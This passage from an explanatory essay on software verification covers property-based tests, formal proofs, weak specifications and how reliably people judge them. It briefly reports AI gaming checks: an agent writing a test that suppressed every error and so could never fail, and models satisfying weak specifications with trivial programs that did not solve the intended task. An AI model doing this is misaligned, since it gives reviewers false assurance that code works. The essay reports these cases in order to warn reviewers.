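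The faulty `should_lock_account` function from earlier is supposed to lock an account when the last three login attempts have all failed, but it counts every failure in the list. The two rules give the same result for login histories of three or fewer attempts, so a tester could try all 15 such histories and find nothing wrong.

| Attempts in the history | Possible histories | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
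| 0 to 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| 5 | 32 | 12 (38%) |
| 6 | 64 | 34 (53%) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 840 (82%) |

Real customers fail less often than this, so the function would make fewer mistakes in practice. But people in a hurry tend to write short, simple tests, and the function gives the right answer on those inputs. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled by their own simple tests in much the same way.

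Larger test suites catch more wrong programs, as they did in Zhang's experiment, but they still cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so some wrong programs will probably pass.

### Tests built from general rules

In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and software generates inputs to look for a counterexample. For the login function, one such rule is that an account should never lock straight after a successful login. With Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, the test could look like this:

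```python
@given(histories)
def test_success_prevents_lock(history):
    assert not should_lock_account(history + [success])
```

Here `histories` generates random lists of attempts, and `success` is one successful attempt. Any history with at least three failures exposes the bug. Half of all five-attempt histories have that many, so the tool should find one almost immediately, without the developer having to think of one.

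A function that never locks any account would also pass this test. A second test, that three failures at the end must always lock the account, would catch that function. But a function that locks accounts after only two failures in a row would still pass both tests.

Models can also suggest rules. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers rules from a function's name, comments and documentation and then tests them. On more than 100 popular Python packages, it produced 984 bug reports. The team checked 50 by hand and found that 56% described real bugs. One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

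The agent also tested some wrong rules. It reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended because the function supports different calendars. The agent also wrote a test that could never fail because the test suppressed every error. It corrected this only after reviewing its own work. So someone who doesn't read the code still needs to check what the tests require and whether they can fail.

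### What a proof establishes

A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. Someone writes a formal specification, a person or model writes a proof that the program meets it, and software called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to read the proof, which is a big advantage over an AI reviewer's explanation.

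Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can't establish whether the formal description of a program matches the real program, or whether the specification matches what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless, because a proof shows only that the formal description meets the specification.

Suppose a shop wants its order totals sorted, and a model writes this:

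```python
def sort_totals(totals):
    return sorted(set(totals))
```

Python's `set` removes duplicates, so if two customers each spent £20, one of the orders disappears. Now suppose the specification has two requirements:

- `ordered(result)`: no number in the result is larger than the one after it.
- `same_items(result, totals)`: every number in the result is in the original list, and every number in the original list is in the result.

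The function meets both requirements for every possible list. `sorted` puts the numbers in order, so the first holds. `set` keeps one copy of each number and adds nothing new, and sorting doesn't change which numbers are there, so the second holds too. The proof is valid, but the function still loses orders when a number appears more than once.

A reviewer could easily approve this specification, because `same_items` sounds like exactly the right requirement. The name is misleading in the same way as a bad name in ordinary code, since the definition ignores how often each number appears. Making the specification strong enough takes some care:

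| What the specification requires | Can we prove that `sort_totals` meets it? | A wrong result it allows for the list 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes | An empty list |
| Ordered, with the same numbers | Yes | 1, 2 |
| Ordered, with the same numbers and the same length | No | 1, 2, 2 |
| Ordered, with each number appearing as often as in the original | No | None |

Property-based tests have the same weakness. Maaz and colleagues' example of a sorting test checks only that the output is in order, so `sort_totals` would pass it no matter how many lists the software tried.

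A specification can also assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model restricted *x* to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the formalised claim applies to no value of *x*, and a checker will accept a proof of it.

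Specifications that are too strict cause less trouble than ones that are too weak, because they make the proof fail, and only then does someone have a reason to look at the specification again. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives an example in which a function should return the first of the longest strings in a list. The generated specification contradicts itself if that string appears twice, so no program can meet it.

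### What models have proved

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write code and proofs. Between them, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, compared with 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

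They also inspected a random sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, models sometimes wrote one that met the specification without solving the intended problem.

Success rates have since risen. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trained models with feedback from a proof checker. On new Dafny tasks, the share of programs that a model wrote and proved correct rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On tasks based on real issues in Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%.

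In the Python tasks, however, the proofs were about small programs that modelled the behaviour each issue required, not about the projects' own code. When an agent also had to write the patch, 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests. That experiment had a different setup, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a proof about such a model doesn't guarantee that the patch works.

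Other teams avoid this gap by proving properties of the compiled program that the computer runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

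EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the bounds:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do.
- Each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- Each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor.
- The proofs rely on a model of how Linux behaves.

Within those bounds, the proofs cover far more inputs than any fuzz test could try. Other teams are extending the method to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what a security firm believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor.

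"It never crashes" is a short specification that applies to almost any program, but proving it would still leave a reviewer to find most of the bugs discussed so far. `should_lock_account`, for example, never crashes on a valid list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Proving more than this requires a more detailed specification. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. People had already written down what that code should do, but most business software has no such document.

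### Proofs after a rewrite

A proof applies to one version of a program, so it may stop working when someone tidies the code. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 rewritten versions of small Lean programs, proved that each behaved exactly like the original, and then checked whether the original proof still worked without changes.

Moving code into a separate helper function broke most of the proofs. Human-written proofs still worked after this kind of change only 4.3% of the time on average, compared with between 13.3% and 26.8% for proofs from three specialised models. Almost all the human proofs began by replacing the function's name with its definition, which after the change could be just a call to the helper.

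These failures were often easy to fix. Among the broken proofs that qualified for a simple automatic repair, changing one name fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs. The human proofs covered only 46 tasks, typically with one line of code, so repairs may be much harder in larger programs. Still, a rewrite like this doesn't change the specification, so nobody has to review the specification again, and a model can do most of the work of repairing the proof.

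### When a model writes the specification

Models can also write specifications, but they might copy a bug from the code. For example, if a model saw `is_leap_year` without the 400-year rule, it could write a specification that also lacks the rule, and the proof would succeed.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write specifications that catch faulty code, using 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were wrong. The models wrote each specification from a plain-language requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or matched the faulty code instead of the requirement. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.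 Reasoning about the code in ordinary language was also better than the formal specifications at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

Familiar systems can mislead models too. Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked Claude for a specification of one database's implementation of Raft, a well-known method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with the database's code.

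A model that reads only the requirement, not the code, would not copy the code's bugs, but it could still misunderstand the requirement. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict for 52.3% of small programming tasks. o3 is now old, so current models probably do better.

### Can people spot a wrong specification?

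If a model can't be trusted to write the specification alone, a person has to check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formal rules for a player's movements in a simulated game of capture the flag. The participants had to judge whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. They were right only 45% of the time on average.

The participants also tended to approve specifications. They judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. This is the same bias that Lubo Argumedo found in people judging code, and a proof checker can't correct it.

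The rules in that experiment were in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time and is notoriously tricky. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand one such logic, warns that a tool will apply a rule even if people have misunderstood it. A specification for a sorting function should be easier to read, but Kaufman and colleagues' participants often accepted incorrect assertions, even though an assertion is a very small specification.

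People's opinions of specifications aren't much help here. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones for clarity and for how well they captured what the program should do. The study didn't test whether the students could spot a wrong specification.

Trying concrete examples might work better than reading formulas. Ye, Yan and colleagues paired each specification with wrong outputs that it should reject. For removing the third item from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the wrong outputs include 1, 2, 4, which is too short, and 1, 2, 4, 4, which ends with the wrong item. A reviewer who tried the order totals 20, 20 with the result 20 would see at once that `same_items` accepts a missing order. But they would have to think of including a duplicate, and testers have the same difficulty with code.

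### How much reading is left

Proofs can save a great deal of reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. But people do have to trust the specifications and the formal description of how the processor works that the proofs depend on, which total about 26,000 lines.

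Reading those 26,000 lines once would take between 22 and 116 hours at the pace of Baum and colleagues' reviewers. Formal specifications are probably slower to read than ordinary code. But other projects can reuse the description of the processor without checking it from scratch each time.

For smaller programs, the amount of reading saved by checking the specification instead of the code varies. In VERINA, the median specification is 4 lines long and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38. The specifications based on real Python issues had a median of 117 lines, compared with 16 for the Dafny programs.

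How much reading a proof saves depends largely on where the code's complexity comes from. A prime test may rely on a theorem that few reviewers know, but its specification is one sentence: return `True` if the number is prime and `False` otherwise. A proof would therefore spare the reviewer nearly all the difficult reading. A complete specification of `loan_days`, by contrast, has to include all the library's exceptions, so checking it would take about as long as checking the function.

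Some requirements are hard to specify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the example of user interfaces, which depend on taste and on what users ask for. Keles also argues against calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties have been proved. A reviewer needs that list to know which behaviour they no longer have to check by hand. If the only proved property is that the program never crashes, they still have to read the logic, so readability still matters.
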